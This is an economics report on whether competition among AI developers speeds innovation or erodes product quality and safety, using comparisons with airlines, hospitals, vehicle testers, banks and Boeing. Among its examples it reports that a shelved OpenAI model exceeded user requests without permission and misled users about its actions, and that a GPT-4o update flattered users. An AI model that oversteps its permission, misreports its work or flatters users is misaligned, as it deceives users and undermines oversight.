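The British evidence suggests that the leading developers, which are closely matched, should respond to a strong entrant by improving faster, and that developers further back may give up. An open-weight entrant that trails the best closed models should mostly affect the developers in the middle. However, AI entrants can copy incumbents through distillation, a threat the British firms didn't face. A leader whose rivals copy quickly is closer to the table's $48 row than its $128 row.

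Intel's case is harder to apply to AI. AI has many first-time buyers, and many customers pay much more for closed models than for open ones with similar test scores. In Goettler and Gordon's model, both conditions favour competition over monopoly. But their main mechanism depends on durable products, and an AI subscription lasts a month. When they made chips wear out faster, innovation fell more with two firms than with one, which favours monopoly. They didn't simulate anything that wears out as quickly as a subscription, so we can't tell from their model whether competition or monopoly would produce more innovation in AI.

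Developers who hurry to release a model before their rivals are like the biologists, with two differences. A developer can often fix a weak model within weeks by training it further, whereas improving a protein structure usually takes a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Customers also care more about which model is best now than about which came first, so coming second hurts a developer less. But the biologists cut corners to avoid losing only about a fifth of their citations, so people can rush even when being first isn't decisive, as it is in the harshest race models.

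## How incumbent AI developers' products changed after rivals entered

Aghion and colleagues' evidence from Britain suggests that closely matched leaders respond to a strong entrant by improving faster. The leading AI developers have improved their models and released new ones more often since rivals arrived. It is much harder to tell whether they would have done so anyway, and whether rushing made some of their products worse.

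### How long a model stays ahead

The research group Epoch AI combines over 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, but when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete.

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days, and the median lead since GPT-4 is about seven weeks. Demirer and colleagues, who use a different index, also find that GPT-4 led for about a year. They report a lead of about a year for GPT-3.5 too, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's release less than four months after ChatGPT's.

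Leads have been short, but OpenAI's top models have mostly been overtaken by newer OpenAI models. The table uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates to show how long each developer, rather than each model, stayed on top.

| Developer in the lead | From | Until | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | February 2024 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | April 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | June 2024 | 72 |
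| Anthropic | June 2024 | September 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | March 2025 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | April 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | November 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | December 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | September 2026 | 86 |

OpenAI held the top spot for 80% of this period. Some changes in the lead were too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead by scoring 0.3 points higher, when the 90% interval around GPT-4's score ran from 121 to 130. The first models whose whole interval lay above GPT-4's were OpenAI's own o1-preview and o1-mini, eighteen months after GPT-4. A rival can put pressure on a leader without passing it, so these scores don't show that OpenAI faced little pressure.

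### Why the faster pace is hard to credit to rivals

While GPT-4 was unchallenged, OpenAI's best score barely moved, rising from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, 40 days after Claude 3 appeared. By December 2024 it was 142.7. In a before-and-after comparison, competition from Anthropic would appear to have sped up OpenAI's progress.

But most of that jump came from a new technique. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding good results. The best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without the technique. Epoch AI dates the acceleration somewhat earlier, to April 2024, and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic all had reasoning models by the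 end of February 2025, so the technique that OpenAI, the incumbent, introduced improved both incumbents' and entrants' models.

Growth in computing power also makes the effect of entry hard to measure. Developers have bought far more computing power, and better models followed. Researchers who ignore this will credit rivals with improvements that the extra chips produced, but adjusting for it may hide part of the effect of entry, because developers bought the chips partly out of fear of rivals. The same difficulty affects prices. Epoch AI attributes the fall in token prices to both competition and efficiency.

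The trend in Epoch AI's scores stayed close to straight from September 2024 to June 2026, through the releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 3. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166, within a point of the earlier trend. If one entrant had pushed the others to go faster, the trend should have steepened after it arrived, so this is decent evidence against a large effect from any single entrant. It doesn't tell us much about competition as a whole, because several strong rivals were competing throughout those years and there is no period without them to compare with.

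The responses of individual companies are easier to examine, because executives sometimes explain them.

### After DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 scored 139.7, three points below o1, which OpenAI offered only to paying customers. Eleven days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to both free and paying users.

OpenAI already planned to release o3-mini before R1 came out, although the timing suggests a rushed reply. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 17 January, three days before R1's release, that o3-mini would be out in a couple of weeks. Google released a reasoning model the day after R1, too soon to have built it in response.

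R1 seems to have had more effect on what OpenAI gave away. Altman announced free access to o3-mini on 23 January, and a few days later wrote on X that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. R1 also showed its full reasoning, which OpenAI's models did not. On 31 January Altman credited R1 with changing OpenAI's thinking on this, and within a week ChatGPT showed users a more detailed version of o3-mini's reasoning. Evidence of this kind is rarely stronger than an incumbent's chief executive naming the entrant as the reason for a change. The effect on release dates is less well documented, since Altman didn't say which releases he had moved or by how much.

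In August 2025 OpenAI also released open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Altman had said in January that the company had been on the wrong side of history about openness. DeepSeek's R1 was probably only part of the reason for the release, because Meta and Alibaba had been releasing strong open-weight models for years.

### The "code red"

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on 18 November 2025. In early December, several newspapers reported that Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo that told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and other products. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, four weeks after GPT-5.1, which had come fourteen weeks after GPT-5.

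OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 is the strongest case of a rival causing an incumbent to rush, although the evidence rests on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who wanted more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped but wasn't why the model came out that week, and that the model had been in the works for a while. Zvi Mowshowitz's review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, has a section headed "Rush Job", though he found no major safety concerns.

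Evidence is mixed on whether the hurry hurt the product. Bug's *ChatGPT 5.2 je stigao, no korisnici tvrde*, a Croatian report, called the model OpenAI's answer to Gemini and described a Reddit thread full of complaints that it was dull, too corporate and worse than GPT-5.1. Bug also notes that unhappy users are always the loudest, and that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. On benchmarks, the most capable version, GPT-5.2 Pro, retook the lead with a score of 155.1, compared with 155.0 on Epoch AI's trend line for that day. The line is partly fitted to that score, but the sprint doesn't appear to have produced an unusually good or bad result.

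### Dropping Sora

In spring 2026 OpenAI abandoned Sora, its video generator, and a Disney partnership built around it. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, called the decision "a little heartbreaking" and explained that the company's next model needed enough computing power (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI focuses on business users amid competition with rival Anthropic*). Most ChatGPT users paid nothing, while business customers' share of revenue had grown from 20% in 2024 to 40%.

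OpenAI's change of direction and Anthropic's part in it are both well documented. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo that Anthropic's focus on coding "gave them an early wedge". GPT-5.5 came out a week after Friar's interview and took first place on Epoch AI's index. Axios judged that OpenAI's coding product had rapidly closed the gap with Anthropic's.

Programmers got a better product, while people who made videos lost theirs. OpenAI moved towards the customers Anthropic served best, whereas airlines facing Southwest added comfort for passengers Southwest didn't serve well. It is less clear how much of this OpenAI would have done without Anthropic. A developer with no rivals that ran short of chips would also have had a reason to move them from free video to paying businesses. There is no sign that OpenAI acted in haste.

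### Autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 at the same price as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In *GPT‑6 Astra*, Willison (2026) called it clearly OpenAI's competitor to Fable. Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 164 for Fable 5.1, but scored 164 on software engineering, compared with 167 for Fable.

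On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and about an hour later OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Willison called the result a new price war. A week later, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched Astra on professional tasks and on coding by agents at a fifth of the token cost. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in the same weeks, at first only to cybersecurity defenders.

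A developer can change an announcement within an hour, and perhaps a price, but not a model. OpenAI may well have timed the launch to take attention from Anthropic, though that is a guess based on when it happened. Buyers benefited, because within a month they could get something close to the best model at a much lower price.

Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks to rebuild its safety tooling after a security incident that summer. The launch still went badly, because the highest-paying subscribers couldn't access the model on the first day. Independent tests collected by Latent Space had mixed results. Astra's hallucination rate on one benchmark fell from 92% to 51%, but the model cost 75% more per task than its predecessor and did worse on several other tests.

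### Products that got worse

The clearest case of an incumbent releasing a worse product is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users found that it flattered them and praised plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. A small trial had shown that users liked the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

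OpenAI said it had trusted what users liked in the moment and had no test for flattery that could have stopped the launch. Neither explanation mentions a rival, although critics have alleged that competition rushed the company. Competition could still have contributed by making users' approval more valuable.

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less warm GPT-5 in August 2025, users complained until Altman promised a "warmer personality" and brought an older model back, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Rocky GPT-5 Rollout Shows Struggle to Remain Undisputed AI Leader*. Futurism's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud* described this as a return to the flattery that had defined GPT-4o. These users were asking for OpenAI's old product rather than leaving for a rival's, even though they could easily have switched.

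GPT-5 is a poor example of a rushed release. It came after a two-year wait and several delays. Part of the problem was a shortage of computing power, which also led OpenAI to limit devoted users to 200 questions a week. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher quoted in Futurism, found that a standard benchmark cost $30 to run on GPT-5 and $400 on Anthropic's Opus 4.1, which was more accurate. GPT-5 disappointed customers who wanted the best answers, but it should have pleased those who wanted decent answers at a lower price.

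It is harder to tell whether competition explains the criticism of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The tester quoted by Forlini "genuinely hated" parts of the model but thought its ability to operate a computer was superb. GPT-6.2 came out only a couple of months after GPT-6, when OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic and Google. It may have been rushed, but that is an inference from the dates, because Forlini reports how people received the model and not how OpenAI made it.

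### Tuning to the rankings

Developers also compete on public leaderboards, where a model can rise without becoming more useful. Raman, Fang and Chen found that the top of the rankings is increasingly crowded, so a gain of a few points matters more.

The best-documented case is Meta's Llama 4, from April 2025. Meta entered an experimental version tuned for conversation on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two anonymous answers they prefer, and it came second. The downloadable version later placed 32nd, and the site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained the model on test questions. On Epoch AI's index, the larger of the two released models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 133, well below R1.

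Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Testing many versions and publishing only the best inflates the score without any improvement in the model. If luck typically moves a score about 10 points up or down, the highest scorer among 27 equally good versions will look about 20 points better than it is. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, including how much private testing helps.

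The usual explanation for Meta's hurry is DeepSeek, whose R1 model had embarrassed Meta, the leading maker of open-weight models, three months earlier. The tuning is established, but the motive for it is only alleged.

Developers' own figures also deserve some suspicion. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's published results after the launch announcement. The changes could simply have corrected errors made in a hurry, but a buyer who compared Astra with Fable on the first afternoon used different numbers from one who compared them the next day.

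### Whether to release now or wait

Dean W. Ball, an AI policy writer whom Willison quotes, argues that developers recoup a significant fraction of a model's enormous training cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the brief period of higher margins.

Suppose a finished model would earn $1 billion a month until a rival releases a better one in four months, then $250 million a month for another eight months. If the launch goes well, releasing it today would bring in $6 billion, and releasing it a month later would bring in $5 billion. But a model released today might launch badly, which would halve all its revenue, and another month of work would remove that risk. Waiting earns more on average only if the chance of a bad launch is above one in three. If the rival's model were a year away, that threshold would fall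 to one in seven. Entry that shortens leads can therefore make developers accept riskier launches even if they care about quality as much as before.

Two facts about the market weaken this. First, Demirer and colleagues found that closed models usually keep their launch price throughout their lives, so the decline is mostly in usage, and much of that usage may move to the same developer's next model. Google's leading models of early and mid-2025 had negligible shares of OpenRouter's traffic by December, but its newer models led in about half of the categories tracked. Second, a bad launch may cost more than half the revenue. Axios reports that companies are avoiding long commitments to any one model so that they can switch. If a bad launch lost 80% of sales, the developer in the example should wait once the risk of one passed about one in five.

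In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, according to Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that the model went beyond what users had asked for, sometimes without permission, and misled them about what it had done. Customers would have noticed the first fault quickly, and the second would have made them doubt everything else. OpenAI also lost fairly little by waiting, because GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and GPT-6.1 Sol was about to offer similar performance at a much lower price. The decision would have been much harder for a developer whose current model was already losing customers to a rival.

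## How competition affected safety in other industries

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over faults that its customers would have noticed. Airlines and hospitals have the same kind of safety problem, because the person at risk is also the customer. In vehicle testing and banking, much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Regulators were active in all four industries and often tightened their rules just as competition increased, so the effect of competition is hard to isolate.

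### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. When Congress ended these controls, many people expected safety to suffer. *Deregulation and Safety* (Savage, 2003) explains that some new airlines would care little about their reputation, and that airlines near bankruptcy might cut maintenance because they couldn't pay crash victims in full anyway. An inexperienced airline might also skimp on training by mistake, because training costs money now and the crashes it prevents may be years away.

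US airlines became safer after deregulation in 1978. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991) reports that accidents per million departures at the established airlines fell by 54% between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which would be expected to rise if airlines had cut maintenance, fell by 71%. Fatal accidents fell from 0.46 to 0.22 per million departures, according to Oster (2012).

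Flying had been getting safer for decades before airline deregulation, so comparing accident rates before and after doesn't isolate its effect. Rose therefore extended the 1955–77 trend into the following years to estimate what accident rates would have been under the old rules. Actual rates stayed close to that estimate, although they were slightly above it from 1987 to 1990. Deregulation probably had little effect on safety.

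In 1979–86, a passenger's risk of dying was 1 in 870,000 flights on 19 new jet airlines, compared with 1 in 11.8 million on airlines established before 1978. But the new airlines had only three fatal accidents, each at a different airline. Studies that count all accidents, including nonfatal ones, mostly find that new airlines were no worse than established ones. One finds that their accident rate was less than half as high, perhaps because regulators watched newly licensed airlines more closely.

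An entrant could make an incumbent less safe by reducing its profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents the following year. Because profits were measured the year before the accidents, the cost of a crash can't explain the link. The link was also stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect good managers making some airlines both safer and more profitable.

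This effect is small compared with the general improvement in safety. On this estimate, an entrant that reduced an incumbent's margin by 5 percentage points would raise the incumbent's accident rate by about 5%, while the rate was falling by half for other reasons. A study of the whole industry could easily miss the effect.

The link between profits and accidents was also concentrated in the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link for the largest. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have held the largest airlines to its standards more tightly, or they may have found it easier to borrow in a bad year. Either explanation suggests that a profit squeeze is most dangerous for a firm that has little money in reserve and gets little attention from regulators.

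A later study complicates this. Madsen examined 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found them safest when their profits were far above or far below target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. If that is right, the most worrying airlines are those just short of their target, which could reach it by cutting maintenance spending slightly. A new competitor that pushed an incumbent's profits far below target might even make it more careful.

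Passengers avoided airlines that had fatal crashes somewhat more once deregulation gave them a choice. Before deregulation, a fatal crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline's flights. After deregulation, an airline that had one lost the equivalent of 10–15% of a month's traffic over the next four months, though this estimate comes from only 13 accidents and is barely statistically significant. Insurers also raised premiums after crashes caused by pilot error, and the higher premiums accounted for a third to a half of the fall in the airline's market value. Even so, airlines hardly ever advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Savage blames market failures for mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety.

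### Hospitals

English hospitals went through two rounds of competition with different pricing rules. In the first, during the 1990s, National Health Service (NHS) hospitals bargained over prices with the local bodies that bought care. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, compared areas with more and fewer competing hospitals as the government first promoted this market and later discouraged it. Hospitals facing more competition had higher death rates among heart-attack patients but shorter waiting times. An earlier version (2003) found that the gap in death rates was widest around 1995, when competition was strongest. Over the whole period, the extra deaths more than cancelled the gains from better medical technology.

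The likely reason is that buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about death rates. Heart-attack patients also arrive as emergencies and rarely choose a hospital, so a hospital that saved money on their care lost few of them to its rivals.

In the 2000s the government moved to fixed prices per patient, so hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. From 2006 it also required family doctors to offer a choice of at least four hospitals for planned treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) used a difference-in-differences comparison of hospitals facing more and less competition, because the 2006 reform should put little pressure on a hospital with no rivals nearby. Deaths from heart attacks fell more between 2003/4 and 2007/8 at hospitals that faced more competition.

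Together these studies suggest that price competition lowers safety and quality competition raises it, but the evidence on quality competition has become weaker. Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, followed patients up to 2010/11 and allowed for different types of heart attack and stroke. The reform's effects on deaths from both were too small to distinguish from zero. It reduced deaths among hip-fracture patients by about 0.6 percentage points, from an average of 3.5%, though the uncertainty range for that estimate runs from almost zero to 1.2 points.

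Patients who could choose their hospital did worse in some cases. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2020) studied planned operations in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS*. For a hospital with an average number of rivals, the reform raised emergency readmissions by 0.57 percentage points (about a tenth) after hip replacements and by 0.30 points (about a sixth) after knee replacements. There was no change for heart bypass patients.

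Their preferred explanation is that the fixed price for a hip or knee replacement was well below its cost. If a hospital loses £500 on each operation, it loses more when a better record attracts more patients. The same hospitals improved their care of hip fractures, which the same department treats, so surgeons may have shifted their effort to those patients. An AI developer has a similar problem with people who use its chatbot for free. Competition gives it a reason to make the product safer for them only if it expects to earn money from them later, through advertising or subscriptions.

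### Vehicle testers and truckers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet exhaust pollution limits, at a price fixed by the state. They earn much more from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return the next year. Customers want their cars to pass, although the exhaust pollutes the air that other people breathe.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) compared similar cars in similar neighbourhoods, using 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by just under a tenth of a percentage point. About 7% of cars fail, so a garage with one more rival passes roughly one in every hundred cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival has about three times this effect.

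Competition raised the pass rate for cars built before 2001 but hardly affected newer ones. The most plausible explanation is cheating. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes before the test, and this is easier to get away with on the older cars because the rules for them are looser. Competition also had no such effect at garages that have no customers to lose because they test only their owners' vehicles, such as those run by police forces and universities.

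Bennett and colleagues conclude that new garages lead the race to the bottom, but their estimates support this only in crowded areas. The increase in leniency with each nearby rival was about four times as large for garages in their first year as for established ones. With no rivals nearby, however, the pass rate at new garages was nearly one percentage point lower. By these figures, a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals within 0.2 miles, and about 6% of garages had that many. In most places, new garages were therefore stricter than established ones, though their presence probably made neighbouring garages more lenient.

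In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for each garage, then revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This wasn't enough to remove the effect of competition. The same result may not hold everywhere. In Thanassoulis's (2022) model, a market with many small firms isn't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to a new rival by specializing, or if the misconduct troubles people emotionally. Passing a polluting car probably troubles a mechanic less than releasing a dangerous model would trouble an AI researcher.

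Trucking had a better outcome. Congress opened it to competition in 1980, and many small firms with worse than average safety records entered. People in other vehicles bear much of the harm when a truck crashes. But the number of fatal crashes involving large trucks stayed about the same while the distance trucks drove doubled, and Savage notes that trucks' crash rate seems to have fallen faster than that of vehicles in general. Congress also passed three safety laws between 1982 and 1986 that raised vehicle standards, introduced a national system of driver licensing and paid for more roadside inspections. Trucking shows that an industry can become safer even as less safe firms enter, when enforcement grows with entry, though we can't tell how safe it would have been with the new laws and without the new firms.

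### Banks with less to lose

In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that competition had made American banks riskier by reducing the value of their charters. A charter is a bank's licence to operate, and it is valuable if the bank expects good profits. Depositors don't watch a bank closely if the government insures their money, so the bank is careful largely because its owners fear losing the charter. Concern for its reputation gives a firm the same incentive to be careful.

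Suppose a bank's owners have $5 million of their own money in it and can make a gamble that is equally likely to gain $8 million or lose $12 million. On average the gamble loses $2 million. But if it fails, the owners lose only their $5 million and the deposit insurer covers the other $7 million, so the gamble is worth $1.5 million to the owners on average. If the bank's charter is worth $4 million, a 50% chance of losing it costs them $2 million on average, so they refuse the gamble. If competition cuts the charter's value to $2 million, that average cost falls to $1 million and they accept the gamble.

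Keeley measured the value of large banks' charters by comparing the market value of their assets with their book value. Banks with more valuable charters held more capital as a cushion against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which means depositors with money at risk thought these banks were safer. Charter values fell after states and regulators loosened banking restrictions, which fits the argument that competition made banks less safe by reducing the value of their charters. But a bank's strength may explain both its valuable charter and its cautious management.

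Later economists have disagreed about the theory and the evidence. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that banks competing for borrowers charge lower interest, which makes the borrowers less likely to take desperate risks and default. In 2010 David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo added that lower interest also leaves banks with less income from repaid loans to cover losses on the others. In their model, the first few rivals usually make a bank safer and later ones make it more likely to fail.

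Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan found that loan losses fell after American states let banks open branches more freely. Liangliang Jiang, Ross Levine and Chen Lin studied the removal of barriers between states and found that more competition made banks substantially riskier and reduced their charter values, as Keeley had argued. Both results can be true, because a bank can make better loans and still take more risk elsewhere, but they don't settle whether competition makes banks dangerous in general.

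### The hurried 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul A320 with more fuel-efficient engines. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing planes for more than a decade, ordered 260 planes from Airbus. Boeing had been considering an entirely new plane, but within weeks it decided to put new engines on its 737 instead, because that would be quicker. It called this version the 737 MAX.

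According to a 2020 report by the Democratic staff of the US House transportation committee, the 737 MAX's new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically based on a reading from a single sensor. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. The standard assumption was that pilots would respond within four seconds. The staff found that Boeing didn't tell the FAA about the test result and left the software out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 and March 2019, the software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

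The committee's staff blamed competition from the A320neo for Boeing's efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. Airlines added to the pressure because they didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed it. Telling pilots about important new software would have made a training requirement more likely. Like the New York drivers, Boeing's customers wanted less of a precaution that protected other people, in this case passengers as well as crews.

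Boeing was responding to an established rival, not a new entrant. Airbus had been selling the A320 since the 1980s, and the two companies already shared almost the whole market for planes of this size. The case shows how a better product from such a rival can affect a firm that is behind. Its closest parallel in AI is OpenAI's "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. A new entrant might cause a similar panic, but an airline would be much more hesitant to order 260 planes from a company that had never built one.

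The 737 MAX is also only one case, and the committee chose it because it went wrong. Airbus faced the same competition, and the A320neo has had no comparable failure. Without Airbus, Boeing would probably have replaced the 737 more slowly, but airlines would still have wanted cheap pilot training.

The FAA was supposed to catch such problems, but it let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the plane keep flying until the second crash. US regulators then grounded it for 20 months, and the affair cost Boeing about $20 billion. Boeing had strong reasons to avoid such a disaster, but its managers evidently didn't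 expect one.

### What inspectors and insurers did

| Industry | Safety under more competition | Inspection | Who paid for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airlines | Kept improving | FAA licensed and inspected airlines | Airlines and insurers, which then raised premiums |
| English hospitals | Worse with negotiated prices, mixed with fixed ones | The state ran most hospitals | The NHS and its patients |
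| New York vehicle testers | Worse | About one audit per garage a year | People who breathed the exhaust |
| US trucking | Kept improving | New licences and roadside checks | Trucking firms and insurers |
| US banks | Disputed | Government supervisors | The deposit insurer |
| Boeing | Worse in one case | Partly by Boeing's own staff | Boeing, its insurers and victims |

All six industries had inspectors, so inspection alone doesn't guarantee safety. In trucking, and among the small commuter airlines that replaced jets on many routes, the government tightened safety rules at about the time competition arrived. The FAA raised its training and maintenance standards for commuter airlines in 1978, and deaths per million passengers then fell by more than half. Inspection was weak where the inspector depended on the firm or customer who wanted a pass.

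American railways lost business in the 1960s, partly because regulators wouldn't let them set competitive prices. They neglected their tracks, and derailments rose. After deregulation, the rate of accidents caused by bad track fell to about a quarter of its 1978 peak. The railways credited higher profits, which paid for repairs, while officials credited their inspections, which became much more frequent from 1978. Investment and inspections rose together for over a decade, and Savage concludes that their effects can hardly be separated statistically.

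Insurance also gave airlines a financial reason to be careful, but it let bank owners take risks at the insurer's expense. Airlines paid more for insurance after a crash that was their fault. Until 1993, American banks paid the same rate for deposit insurance however risky they were.

AI developers face little outside safety oversight so far. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and California passed a law with some similar duties in 2025. Neither requires a regulator to approve a model before its release, as the FAA must approve a plane. Much outside testing also depends on the developer's permission, which gives evaluators some of the same reasons to be lenient as a garage that inspects cars and wants its customers to return.

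Some insurers have begun to sell cover for mistakes by AI systems, while several large ones asked American regulators in 2025 to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Airline insurers can base premiums on decades of crashes, but AI insurers have very few serious accidents to go on, so they can't yet confidently charge a careless developer much more than a careful one.

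## How competition has affected AI developers' spending on safety

It is hard to tell how competition has affected AI developers' safety spending because no developer publishes a safety budget that outsiders could follow from year to year or compare with a rival's. Developers also disagree about what such a budget should include, and they often count product safety and external safety together.

### Stand-ins for a safety budget

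The number of people who work on safety is the simplest substitute for spending figures, but job titles differ between companies and staff move between teams. In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, and moved some of the researchers elsewhere in the company. A count of that team's members would have fallen to zero, though some of the work continued. AI agents have made headcounts even less informative. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Two safety teams of the same size could therefore do very different amounts of work.

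Computing power is a harder measure of safety spending to inflate than job titles, but developers rarely disclose how they divide it. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, but people familiar with the team later told reporters that it never received anything close to that. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company acquired more computing power, since 20% of the original supply is only 2% of a supply ten times as large. Gan's race model assumes that every lab spends 5% of its computing power on safety, but outsiders cannot check that figure.

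Published evaluations are easy to count but are an unreliable measure of safety spending, because developers choose which tests to publish and a long document full of automated tests may have cost little. California and the EU now require some of this disclosure, so longer documents may only reflect the change in law.

Outside ratings combine several of these proxies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades the largest developers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, in July 2025. The panel relies mostly on what companies publish or tell the institute, so a developer can improve its grade by publishing a policy it already followed. The institute has also changed its indicators between editions, so a higher grade doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become more careful.

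### Testing time at OpenAI

The most direct evidence that competition has cut safety work is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had reduced safety testing from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 but now sometimes had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Some researchers inside the company said that it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

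When OpenAI tested GPT-4, no rival had a comparable model. By April 2025, a new model usually kept the lead for only weeks. OpenAI's testing time fell as competition grew, as the race models predict. But this compares OpenAI only with its own past, and other changes over that period may also have shortened testing.

When Obsolete, an AI newsletter, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. The policy suggests an explanation for shorter testing that doesn't involve competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that it can now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Experts look more closely at a model only if those tests leave doubts. A modest update to a model that OpenAI has already tested should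 take less time to test than GPT-4 did.

Automation probably explains part of the cut, but it is a less convincing explanation for risks that take real experiments to assess. Anthropic has supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models help people do dangerous biology, and found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results arrive. A developer that releases models faster therefore gets less out of slow tests, even if it pays for as many of them. Its total testing time can also fall. A developer that tests one model a year for six months does 26 weeks of testing, while one that tests six models a year for a week each does six weeks.

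The reports are good evidence that OpenAI spent less time testing each model, since eight people described it and OpenAI didn't dispute the figures in its reply. They are weaker evidence that competition was the reason. They also can't show how many dangers the shorter tests missed, if any.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI published the updated framework four days after the Financial Times story. It defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while still developing it.

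Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had done this and judge that weaker safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would then have to announce the change and, "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

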